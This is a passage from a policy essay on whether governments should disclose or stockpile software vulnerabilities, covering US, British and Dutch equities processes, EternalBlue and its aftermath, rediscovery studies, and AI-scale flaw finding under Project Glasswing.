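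The published page gives the number of disclosures, 39, but not what share of the board's decisions they made up. If they were 91 percent of the decisions that year, the board retained about four flaws. If they were half, it retained 39. The law also requires ODNI to include how many of the 39 vendors went on to patch, but the page omits this because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. The appendices should go back to 2018, but when Zetter wrote, only the one for 2023 was public. The intelligence committees receive a classified version with the number of flaws submitted and excluded. Senator Ron Wyden's office considers even that insufficient for proper oversight, and wants the public to know how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones.

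None of this proves that the government has a large stockpile. At a hacker conference in August 2016, Healey asked the audience how many flaws the NSA held, and most people raised their hands for hundreds. He told them this was a misconception, according to Fortune (2016). A smaller stockpile would be somewhat reassuring, but a single flaw on the scale of Heartbleed would be enough to expose much of the internet.

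### Why agencies want to keep some flaws

The agencies' main argument is that they can get some intelligence only by exploiting undisclosed flaws. A well-run foreign service trains its staff to ignore suspicious messages, installs patches quickly and encrypts what it sends, so a zero-day may be the only way in. *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017) quotes Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, on "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". The NSA also argues that keeping flaws can help defense. It might break into an adversary's network and discover even more dangerous flaws that the adversary is using, so keeping one flaw for a while could lead to the repair of several others.

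Critics such as Schneier reply that defence matters more than offence and that the government should patch almost everything it finds. The public record can't settle that dispute, because the intelligence successes are secret. But the argument from necessity justifies keeping a particular flaw for a particular target, after someone has checked whether another route exists. It is much weaker for flaws that might be useful one day, and an agency whose AI system finds several hundred flaws a month will struggle to show that it needs each one.

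Police make a related argument about encryption. When only the sender and recipient can read a message, investigators may press companies to weaken the protection for everyone. Reuters reported that the US government paid the security firm RSA to include encryption compromised by the NSA in its software. Such a weakness is in every copy. With a warrant and an existing flaw, officers can instead break into one suspect's phone and leave everyone else's encryption intact. On this view, a government that reported every flaw would soon face stronger demands to weaken encryption by law.

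This is a good reason to prefer targeted hacking to weakened encryption, and many people who distrust surveillance could accept it. It is a weaker reason to keep zero-days, because everyone else with the same phone stays vulnerable until the police report the flaw. Suspects are also slow to install updates, so investigators can often use an N-day. Where they can't, they could use the zero-day for the case at hand and report it soon afterwards. A government that has access to flaws can still ask for weaker encryption.

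Reporting a flaw after using it can expose past operations, a risk that outsiders tend to underrate. Once the volunteers publish their notice, the foreign ministry's security staff can search old records for signs that someone used the flaw before the patch existed, work out what the intruders took, and perhaps connect the intrusion to others that relied on the same tools or servers. An agency could lose several operations by reporting one flaw, and any human source who had helped with them could be in danger.

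The American process already partly addresses this concern. The board can inform the vendor indirectly, and an agency can wait until an operation is over and its traces are gone. If Menn's officials are right that the NSA often reports flaws it has already used, the agency evidently finds the danger manageable in many cases. If an agency reports an AI-found flaw within days of discovery, before anyone has used it, the report cannot expose a past operation. This favours a pledge with a short deadline over one that allows years of temporary use, even from the agencies' own point of view.

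Obligations to others also limit what an agency can disclose. If an American agency reported a flaw it had received from an ally, it would make the flaw useless to the ally, which may still be using it, and the ally would probably share less in future. Sellers of flaws would react similarly. The charter's exemptions exist because governments must be able to keep their word if anyone is to work with them.

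However, governments negotiate these agreements. They could refuse any contract that rules out disclosure, or insist on a date after which either side may report the flaw. Sellers would charge more or walk away, but a government could choose to accept that. Agreements between allies could even help, because Charlet and colleagues expect states with equities processes to find it easier to share vulnerability information with like-minded countries. A pledge limited to flaws that a state's own AI systems discover would leave existing promises to partners untouched, though it would not cover flaws the state buys.

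Finally, the agencies fear that rivals will not disclose the flaws they find. Charlet and colleagues, who favour equities processes, concede that Russia and North Korea may not care about public cybersecurity and will not discuss the trade-offs openly. A country that reports every flaw would then help secure its rivals' computers without getting any reports in return.

The usual reply is that disclosure benefits a state even if its rivals don't reciprocate. If a rival already holds the video library flaw, a patch takes it away from the rival too, and the hospitals at home are safer whatever the rival decides to report. The strength of this argument depends on how often two states hold the same flaw, which studies of rediscovery try to measure. If the overlap is large, reporting deprives rivals of many flaws they could have used. If it is small, reporting mostly protects against future finders,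 and the agencies can fairly complain that they are giving up more than they gain. Either way, fear of non-reciprocation is mainly an argument against promising to report everything. The United States and Britain both adopted a presumption of disclosure without waiting for Russia to agree.

### Dutch and British presumptions of disclosure

Dutch law on police hacking includes a presumption of this kind. Under the Computer Crime Act III, in force since March 2019, investigators who learn of an unknown flaw are expected to report it to the vendor. A prosecutor can postpone the report only for a weighty investigative reason and with authorisation from an investigating judge. The American process has no such outside judge. Dutch police may still break into suspects' devices. The Dutch rule is also narrower than the American process because it governs police work and not espionage, and it cannot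 help with flaws hidden inside a commercial tool that the police do not understand.

In Britain, the presumption of disclosure applies to the intelligence agency itself. GCHQ acknowledged its equities process in November 2018. The starting position is always that disclosure will be in the national interest, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* from IPCO, the independent office that oversees the use of British surveillance powers. To keep a flaw secret, GCHQ must find a "clear and overriding" national security benefit, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*.

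In Britain, a technical panel considers each flaw first. Its members come from GCHQ, the other intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence, according to IPCO's report for 2018. An Equity Board can then bring in other departments. An official from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that protects British networks, usually chairs the board, and the head of the NCSC chairs an oversight committee that takes disputed cases. The defensive side therefore holds the chair in Britain, while in the United States other agencies can outvote it.

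In ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, gave two grounds for withholding a flaw. One is an overriding intelligence case. The other is that disclosure could leave the product's users less secure, which might happen if nobody can write a patch and the notice only helps attackers. A sensible pledge would need to allow for this second ground, which has nothing to do with spying.

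Levy called it naïve to think the government should disclose every flaw. He argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the intelligence agencies would keep looking for flaws and the defenders would see fewer of them. That is a reasonable defence of keeping both jobs in one organisation, but it does not explain why so few outsiders should help decide what to disclose. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* objected that the people deciding seem to come almost entirely from the intelligence community, and asked for representatives of industry and civil society.

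In Britain, flaws that outside researchers report to the NCSC do not enter the equities process, according to SecurityWeek, so a researcher who reports a flaw in a government website need not fear that GCHQ will keep it for its own use. Critics of the US charter might want the same guarantee, and it would matter a great deal to an AI company deciding whether to share its findings with a government.

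There is good evidence that Britain reports serious flaws while conducting offensive operations. Robert Hannigan, then head of GCHQ, said in 2015 that the agency had disclosed vulnerabilities in every major mobile and desktop platform. Lawfare noted that the NCSC later reported a major vulnerability to Microsoft. Over the same period, according to Charlet and colleagues, Britain and the United States spoke openly about their cyber operations against the Islamic State group. A presumption of disclosure did not stop either country from conducting such operations. It is harder to tell how much the presumption restrained them, because Britain publishes no regular count of the flaws it keeps, and the agencies might have reported the same ones anyway.

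Independent inspection gives Britain some protection that American outsiders lack. IPCO began overseeing the process at GCHQ's invitation, and regulations gave that role a statutory basis on 8 December 2022. Its inspectors visited twice in 2019, watched the Equity Board at work, and saw evidence of careful decisions about individual vulnerabilities. But IPCO questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time, and recommended that GCHQ consider how to improve ministers' oversight. Assessing combined risk becomes more urgent as AI raises the number of cases. A board could make a defensible decision about each of 300 flaws in hospital software and still leave hospitals with a total risk that no minister had approved.

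## How secret flaws get out: EternalBlue and the studies of rediscovery

The two main ways a government can lose a secret flaw are theft and discovery by someone else. The best-documented theft is of EternalBlue, an exploit the NSA wrote for a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing software. Criminals and foreign states then used it against hospitals, ports and factories.

### From the NSA to WannaCry and NotPetya

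The NSA used EternalBlue for five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked*, which draws on Washington Post reporting. A former official called the intelligence it produced "unreal". A former employee told the Post that a target who noticed the exploit could use it in return, putting the whole US military's computers at risk. Some staff wanted to tell Microsoft, SC Magazine reports, but the agency kept the flaw secret, as the American review process allowed.

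In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools. The first batch worked against network equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. How the group got the tools is still not publicly known. Fortune (2016) reports that the leaders of the FBI's investigation came to focus on a mistake by someone at the NSA, and to discount some officials' suspicions of another leaker like Snowden or a Russian break-in at its headquarters. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a study by Healey and graduate students at Columbia, concludes that under the government's own stated policy the NSA should almost certainly have told the manufacturers about the flaws that the first batch exploited.

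After learning that the Shadow Brokers also had EternalBlue, the NSA privately warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017 for every version of Windows it then supported. But according to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, NSA officials did not tell the public how serious the flaw was. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April.

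WannaCry followed on 12 May. It encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used a modified EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines. It infected more than 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 81 health service trusts in England and estimated that they had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of worldwide damage range from about $4 billion to $8 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

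NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, did more damage. On 27 June it spread from a corrupted update to Ukrainian tax software into the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine, destroying data while disguised as ransomware. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the drug maker Merck about $870 million. A White House assessment put the total at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments attributed the attack to Russia's military. Not all of the damage can be blamed on the NSA's decision to keep the flaw, because NotPetya also stole passwords and used them to reach computers that already had the patch.

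### Two lessons from one theft

Within days of WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen (Fortune, 2017). The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because a stolen exploit is harder to notice than a missing missile. The thief copies the exploit and leaves the original in place, so the agency may go on using it without knowing that anyone else has it. Seven months passed between the first Shadow Brokers release and Microsoft's patch. The NSA knew throughout that someone had taken some of its tools, but it is not publicly known when it realised that EternalBlue was among them.

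There may have been another such leak since those of 2016 and 2017. Schneier's April 2026 newsletter covered the possible leak of a US government tool for hacking iPhones (Schneier, 2026).

The second lesson is that a flaw can still do great damage after it is disclosed and patched, which complicates the case for disclosure. WannaCry arrived 59 days after the patch and NotPetya 105 days after it, when the flaw was already an N-day. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98 percent of the computers WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available, so most victims could have protected themselves. The NSA had eventually disclosed the flaw to the vendor, as a pledge would require, but the damage still ran to billions of dollars.

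If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, users would have had years to install the patch before WannaCry instead of two months. Microsoft was also still supporting Windows XP then. It stopped in 2014, and had to issue an emergency patch for XP the day after WannaCry began. A defender of retention can fairly say that slow patching caused more of the harm than secrecy did, but with earlier disclosure far fewer computers would still have been unpatched in 2017.

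The theft also gave attackers a reliable exploit that a skilled agency had tested for years, which a report to Microsoft would not have done. In 2017 a criminal who had only the patch to study would have needed time and expertise to build one. The advantage of having a stolen exploit is shrinking. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, notes that AI systems are good at working backwards from a patch to an exploit, and that users now have to install patches "immediately". A disclosure pledge made today would therefore depend more on fast patching than one made in 2012 would have.

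### Two attempts to measure rediscovery

Too few thefts are known to estimate how often they happen. Rediscovery is easier to study, and two American teams published estimates in 2017, before AI systems were finding flaws in large numbers.

For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used records of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The records came from a private group of vulnerability researchers, to which Ablon and Bogart gave the pseudonym BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone else had publicly disclosed the flaws behind the exploits, and found that more than half were still unknown to the public.

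The researchers estimated that exploits last an average of 6.9 years after discovery, based on the 127 with good enough dates. So many of these were still secret when the study ended that the average depends on a statistical model, which extends the curve beyond the data. A quarter of the exploits lasted a year and a half or less, half lasted no more than about five years, and a quarter lasted longer than nine and a half. Nothing the researchers tested, including the type of flaw and whether the source code was open, reliably predicted how long an exploit would last. An equities board therefore cannot assume that it can pick out the flaws that will stay secret.

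Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share of a stockpile that its owner would have to discard at each regular check because other people had found and disclosed the flaws. The median was 5.76 percent with yearly checks and 0.87 percent with checks every 90 days. Over the whole 14 years it was 40 percent. Either side of the argument can quote a figure from this study that suits it by leaving out the period.

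Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public bug reports instead. They collected 2,679 records of mostly high-severity and critical flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how many flaws a second, independent party had reported before a patch came out. The rate was 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. Only two of the 57 OpenSSL flaws had a recorded second finder. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the duplicate reports arrived within a month of the first.

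These figures are revised. Critics found problems soon after the paper first appeared, in July 2017, and in *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes. They had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, but Google's automatic testing had generated many of those reports and some people had reported the same bug twice. When they rechecked the records by hand, the rates for both browsers fell by about three percentage points.

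The other mistake bears more directly on government stockpiles. In the first version, Herr and colleagues combined their rates with an estimate of the NSA's holdings and suggested that rediscovery of flaws the agency held might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They withdrew this claim because nobody outside government knows what kinds of flaws the agency keeps. It still circulates in copies of the original abstract, but advocates of a pledge should not rely on it.

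### Why the two estimates differ

The RAND sample consists of flaws that professionals chose because they could turn them into working exploits. These professionals may search in places, and with methods, that most other researchers don't. The sample is therefore more like an intelligence agency's collection than a list of browser bugs is, and its rediscovery rate is probably lower. But Ablon and Bogart could only count rediscoveries that someone had disclosed. If a Chinese or Russian agency had found one of the same flaws and kept it secret, they would have counted it as undiscovered. Their 5.76 percent is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often anyone finds the same flaw. They accept that two secretive groups might overlap more than their data show, because the groups want similar flaws, or less, because each needs only a few for any one target.

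Herr and colleagues studied popular software that many people search for flaws, often with the same tools and in the hope of a reward from the vendor. They also counted Google's own testing system as a finder when an outsider reported the same flaw. Both choices raise the rediscovery rate, and many of the flaws may have been of no use to a spy. However, they stopped counting once a patch was out, because few people report a flaw that the vendor has already fixed, and this lowers the rate. A flaw that an agency keeps secret gets no patch, so other people have years to find it.

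The official records are also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL credits only one, so the best-known rediscovery is missing from the count.

An executive at Exodus, a security firm that sells exploits, gave a much shorter estimate than RAND's. He told Motherboard, in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that the average shelf life he had seen was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. That is one seller's impression, but in RAND's own data, flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Flaws that governments buy may be much less exclusive than those their own staff discover.

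### What the rates mean over several years

Suppose that each year other people find a share *p* of the flaws that an agency is keeping secret. After *t* years, the share that only the agency knows about is (1 − *p*)^*t*. At a rate of 20 percent, 80 percent are still known only to the agency after one year, and 64 percent (80 percent of 80 percent) after two.

| Share that others find each year | Exclusive after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
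|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (yearly median in Ablon and Bogart) | 94% | 89% | 75% |
| 13.5% (implied by their average life of 6.9 years) | 87% | 75% | 48% |
| 20% (near the top of the range in Herr and colleagues) | 80% | 64% | 33% |
| 50% (an assumption) | 50% | 25% | 3% |

The first two rows come from the same study but disagree. If exploits face a constant risk and last 6.9 years on average, about 13.5 percent drop out each year and roughly half are left after five years. That matches what Ablon and Bogart observed when they followed individual exploits, but the 75 percent in the first row does not. The gap probably arises because the yearly figure is a median of widely varying rates and covers a larger set of exploits. The second row is the better guide to how long a particular flaw will stay secret, and the more often quoted figure of 5.7 percent makes retention look safer than it was.

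The formula also treats every flaw as equally easy to find. Suppose half the flaws in a stockpile are easy, so that others find 50 percent of them a year, and half are hard, so that others find 2 percent. After five years, 47 percent of the stockpile would still be exclusive, nearly all of it hard flaws, whereas applying the first-year average of 26 percent throughout would give only 22 percent. An agency could reasonably reply to the table that its best secrets last much longer than the average suggests, but that would no longer hold if a new search method made the hard flaws easy to find.

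A low rediscovery rate is less reassuring for a whole stockpile than for a single flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, a review board acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose anything. That is reasonable for a single flaw, but an agency with 50 flaws, the bottom of the range that Herr and Schneier took from the Columbia research, should expect others to find about three of them a year even at an annual rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent. If the finds are independent, the chance that others find at least one within the year is about 95 percent. British inspectors raised the same kind of combined risk with GCHQ.

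### Sparse flaws or dense ones

Rediscovery rates also matter to an older argument about whether disclosure improves security at all. In 2014 Dan Geer, then chief security officer of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, proposed that the US government buy up the world's vulnerabilities, offering ten times any competing bid, and publish them. Sellers who held out would risk someone else finding the same flaw and selling it first. Publication would make rivals' stockpiles worthless without the government needing to know what was in them.

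Geer's plan works only if flaws are sparse. Fixing one of six flaws in a program removes a sixth of an attacker's options, but fixing one of six thousand makes no noticeable difference. Geer believed flaws were sparse enough for the plan to succeed.

Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them*, thought software flaws were plentiful but still recommended fixing almost all of them. Plentiful flaws weaken the case for disclosure, because American and Chinese agencies will mostly find different ones, and an American report to a vendor will take little away from China. Schneier recommended disclosure anyway because some flaws are easier to find than others, so when one person finds a flaw, another has likely just found it or soon will.

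So believing that flaws are dense is not enough to justify keeping them secret, because each flaw is then also worth less to the agency, which can find another to replace any it reports. If flaws are sparse, disclosure helps the public more, but the agency also loses more. The choice also depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws, according to a reader's comment under Schneier (2015), *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software*. If they do, patching helps even when flaws are many, but if they find different ones, patching won't stop the attackers even when flaws are few.

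A simple model shows how AI could change this argument. Suppose a program contains 2,000 flaws and two agencies each find ten at random. The chance that the second agency also holds any particular flaw found by the first is ten in 2,000, or half a percent. If AI lets each agency find 1,000 of the same 2,000 flaws, the chance rises to 50 percent, and a state that reports its finds takes away about half of its rival's. The chance depends on the share of all flaws that the other side has found, so strong enough searching can make rediscovery as likely in software with many flaws as in software with few.

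In September 2026 Schneier predicted that the number of flaws coming to light would keep rising as AI systems improve, then fall as the systems run out of flaws to find. He did not know how high the number would go or when it would start to fall. If he is right about the fall, each repair will matter more as fewer flaws remain, which is what Geer had argued.

### What is known about rediscovery by AI

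The model assumes that AI systems search at random, and the real overlap between them could be higher or lower. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often different AI systems independently find the same flaws. Researchers could measure this with a simple experiment, running several systems separately on the same code, confirming the flaws each reports and counting the matches. Until then, the 50 percent row in the table remains an assumption.

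Different searchers using AI may well find many of the same flaws, because developers train their systems on much of the same public code and published accounts of past flaws, and anyone can rent the leading models. Fuzzing, an older kind of automatic testing that feeds a program junk data until it crashes, is a precedent. Herr and colleagues observed that when a testing tool is widely available, malicious parties are more likely to use it too, and so to find the same flaws. The overlap could be smaller, though, because an AI system may take a different path through a large program each time it runs, and an agency may have private models or far more computing power than other searchers.

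One recent account suggests that rediscovery can happen very fast once a searcher has a hint. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, describes how his AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. He could have exploited it well before the public patch. Other people were already discussing this flaw, so the anecdote doesn't show how often people rediscover flaws that nobody has mentioned.

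Experts could sometimes do the same without AI. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that a hint about which piece of code contained a bug was enough for them to find it, so many avoided talking about their work. AI gives this ability to people with much less experience. An agency's secret could now be at risk if a target merely works out which program the intruders came through. Coordinated disclosure has the same problem while the vendor is preparing a patch.

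Google Threat Intelligence Group also found that AI is changing which types of vulnerabilities people discover, as well as how fast they discover them. This is another reason to treat the rediscovery rates from 2017 as historical, because they describe how often human researchers, using the tools of their time, found the same vulnerability twice.

### Can an agency simply find more?

The forecast that governments will have fewer exploits comes mainly from Matthew Green, a cryptographer whose analysis Ofonagoro summarises. He argues that if phone makers use AI to continuously find and fix flaws in their own software, the companies that sell hacking tools will have fewer flaws to exploit. Government agencies would then lose access to phones even if nobody strengthened the encryption. No government has published figures showing that its supply of exploits has shrunk, and probably none would.

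One objection is that AI also refills a stockpile, since an agency that loses ten exploits can use its own systems to find ten more. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin argues that AI's growing skill at writing exploits will mostly favour attackers, because defenders who patch quickly risk breaking their own systems. He describes a big jump in that skill during 2026.

Cheaper exploits would matter to governments. RAND estimated that a US military programme would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon each year. AI could reduce part of that bill, but writing the exploit was never the main obstacle. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to write one, and Ablon and Bogart attribute most of a zero-day's price to scarcity rather than labour. An agency would still need to test each exploit,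 adapt it to new versions of the software and employ people to use it. Chauvin himself distinguishes writing an exploit from intruding into a live network.

If an agency adds ten useful flaws a year and others find 5.7 percent of its stock each year, the stock will settle at about 175, where losses equal additions. If AI raises the rate to 50 percent, ten new flaws a year will support a stock of only 20. To keep 175, the agency would have to add about 88 a year, which an AI system might well manage. The agency would then have the same access as before, but the public would face about 88 flaws a year that the agency had known about and someone else had found, up from ten.

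The danger depends on who else finds the flaws. If it is mostly vendors running AI on their own code, they repair the flaws and the agency has wasted its effort. If it is criminals or rival states, the public is harmed.

The supply of new flaws is uncertain too. Vendors that search their code before releasing it will leave fewer flaws for an agency to find. But AI also writes a growing share of new software and may introduce new flaws. Geer noted in 2014 that machines were writing some web applications and that these contained flaws. He thought this might change his analysis but could not tell in which direction.

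If an agency can easily refill its stockpile, it gives up little by reporting a flaw, so easy refilling would be a poor argument against disclosure. It would also undermine the claim that a particular flaw is the only way to reach a particular target, which is the strongest reason for keeping one.

These changes are unlikely to affect all software equally. Vendors, researchers and criminals will use AI first on browsers, phones and popular open-source code, so they should find an agency's secret flaws there soonest. An agency could keep flaws secret longest in software that few others examine, such as the control systems of factories and power stations. These systems are also slow to repair. RAND found that minor updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones, but every 178 days for industrial control systems.

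## Project Glasswing: finding and reporting flaws at machine scale

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April 2026, provides the clearest public record of AI finding flaws faster than people can repair them. Anthropic and eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, used Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to search their own products and open-source code. By the time of the announcement, the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

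According to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the model's skill at security work came from better reasoning about code and a greater ability to work unsupervised, as Anthropic did not train it for that work. An engineer gives the model a short instruction and access to a program. The model then guesses where the code might fail, tests those guesses and returns a report with a working exploit. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts on an undefended network.

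### Who could use the model

Anthropic chose the participants. Besides the named launch partners, it gave access to more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software, and IBM joined in May. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group included organisations in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

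Firms in China and Russia, such as Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky, could not take part in Glasswing at any stage. Anthropic does not offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it also barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. These rules predate Glasswing, but they meant American vendors could search their software with a much stronger tool than their Chinese competitors had. This makes it harder for disclosure to build trust between the United States and China.

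### What Anthropic has counted

Anthropic and roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Anthropic model. Outsiders couldn't check the overall total because most of the flaws were still secret when the report was published.

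By 22 May, Anthropic's own search of open-source software had covered more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent deserved the high or critical rating, so about 28 percent were real but less serious than the model had rated them.

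Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for this work listed 37,966 candidates by 2 November. The firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2 percent of those to be real, but that share includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. The security firm VulnCheck notes that maintainers are the ones who can answer such questions. Anthropic accepts that the number of patches measures the programme's effect more reliably, although it lags behind discovery.

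In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. A public ledger now addresses part of this complaint. For each finding it reports or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the full details. After the period for private repair ends, Anthropic publishes the details, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that they match (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The ledger held 7,349 entries on 2 November. Readers can use it to check that Anthropic has not altered a finding since entering it, but not that Anthropic entered every finding. A government that adopted the same method would face the same doubt.

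### Did access make software safer?

Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, tested the programme's effect using public vulnerability records instead of Anthropic's counts. Mosk compared 13 firms that had access (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that never had it, over the six months before and after the launch. For each firm and month, Mosk took the logarithm of one plus the number of flaws published, then removed the firm's usual level and any change common to all firms that month to isolate the extra growth at firms with access.

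That extra growth was 0.784 on the logarithmic scale, or about 120 percent. That is about 36 more disclosures per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. High-impact flaws increased the most, by about two and a half times. When Mosk repeated the test as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects an older trend.

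The size of the effect depends a lot on the comparison group. Chinese vendors are mostly smaller and disclose under different rules. They also have their own AI tools, so the comparison with them measures what Mythos adds to those tools. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the firms with access increased their disclosures by only about 40 percent, and that estimate is less certain. It also covers just the first two months, because some of the 26 may have gained access in June.

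The firms' own security teams accounted for only about a third of the additional disclosures. Reports from outside researchers, who could not use Mythos, roughly tripled, so some of the increase probably came from other AI tools or from more people searching. But the firms' own teams went from finding about four flaws per firm each month to finding 32, which is hard to explain without the new model.

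Mosk found that vendors took no longer to repair flaws than before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The data came from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and records when a fix appears. But the records include only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. The 13 firms together published about 470 additional flaws a month, while Glasswing's participants found 10,000 serious ones in the first month. A large backlog could therefore exist without appearing in these data.

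The results on attacks are the most relevant to a disclosure pledge. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the firms' flaws either before publication or within a month after it. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, mainly because a smaller share of flaws were already under attack when the firms published them. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established. The share fell because the firms published many more flaws that attackers were not using, while the number of exploited flaws did not change.

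Publishing far more flaws did not visibly increase attacks on these firms' products, which should somewhat reassure supporters of mass disclosure. This does not show that disclosure prevented attacks. If vendors were finding the flaws that attackers already knew about, the number of zero-day attacks should have fallen, but it had not by autumn. The effect may take longer to appear, since attackers had probably prepared many of those exploits before April. Exploitation is also so rare that a moderate change in either direction would not show up in the data.

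Glasswing also changed where outside researchers looked for flaws. Those who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in code from other vendors outside China. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. If a government searched popular products with AI, independent researchers might similarly move to neglected software. That would be useful, but their reports would then go to vendors less able to handle them.

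### More reports than repairs

The volunteers who maintain the video library have no security department to handle extra work. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. Several said they were severely short of capacity, partly because others were sending them poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Coopersmith (2026) recorded the open-source figures for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, on a security mailing list, so they can be compared with the November figures.

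| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, while maintainers released about three patches a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. That estimate probably overstates the problem, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without a public notice, and some of the reports are false alarms. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because they had asked for the raw findings.

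The usual deadlines for coordinated disclosure don't fit this volume well. Anthropic follows the convention that a finder publishes 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The deadline pressures vendors that ignore reports. For the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 90 days had passed by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches were for these flaws, more than 900 of the reports would still have had no known patch in November. Some were duplicates or false alarms, but a finder who applied the deadline without exceptions would have published many flaws that attackers could still use. But if finders extend the deadline whenever maintainers are busy, it no longer pressures slow vendors.

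The public catalogues are also falling behind. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), used to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database, but no longer does so for entries it considers low priority. Submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, so the problem began well before Mythos. In April 2026 a NIST official said of the database team that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). In August the agency asked for advice on modernising the database, and *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes. Until something replaces the missing analysis, a hospital's IT staff may see a new entry that does not show how serious the flaw is or whether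 their equipment contains the affected code.

### Attackers read the patches too

Neither Anthropic nor Mosk can see when users install the patches, but Google's data suggest that attackers are taking advantage of the delay. Across all software, vendors and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that the number attackers were known to exploit rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026.

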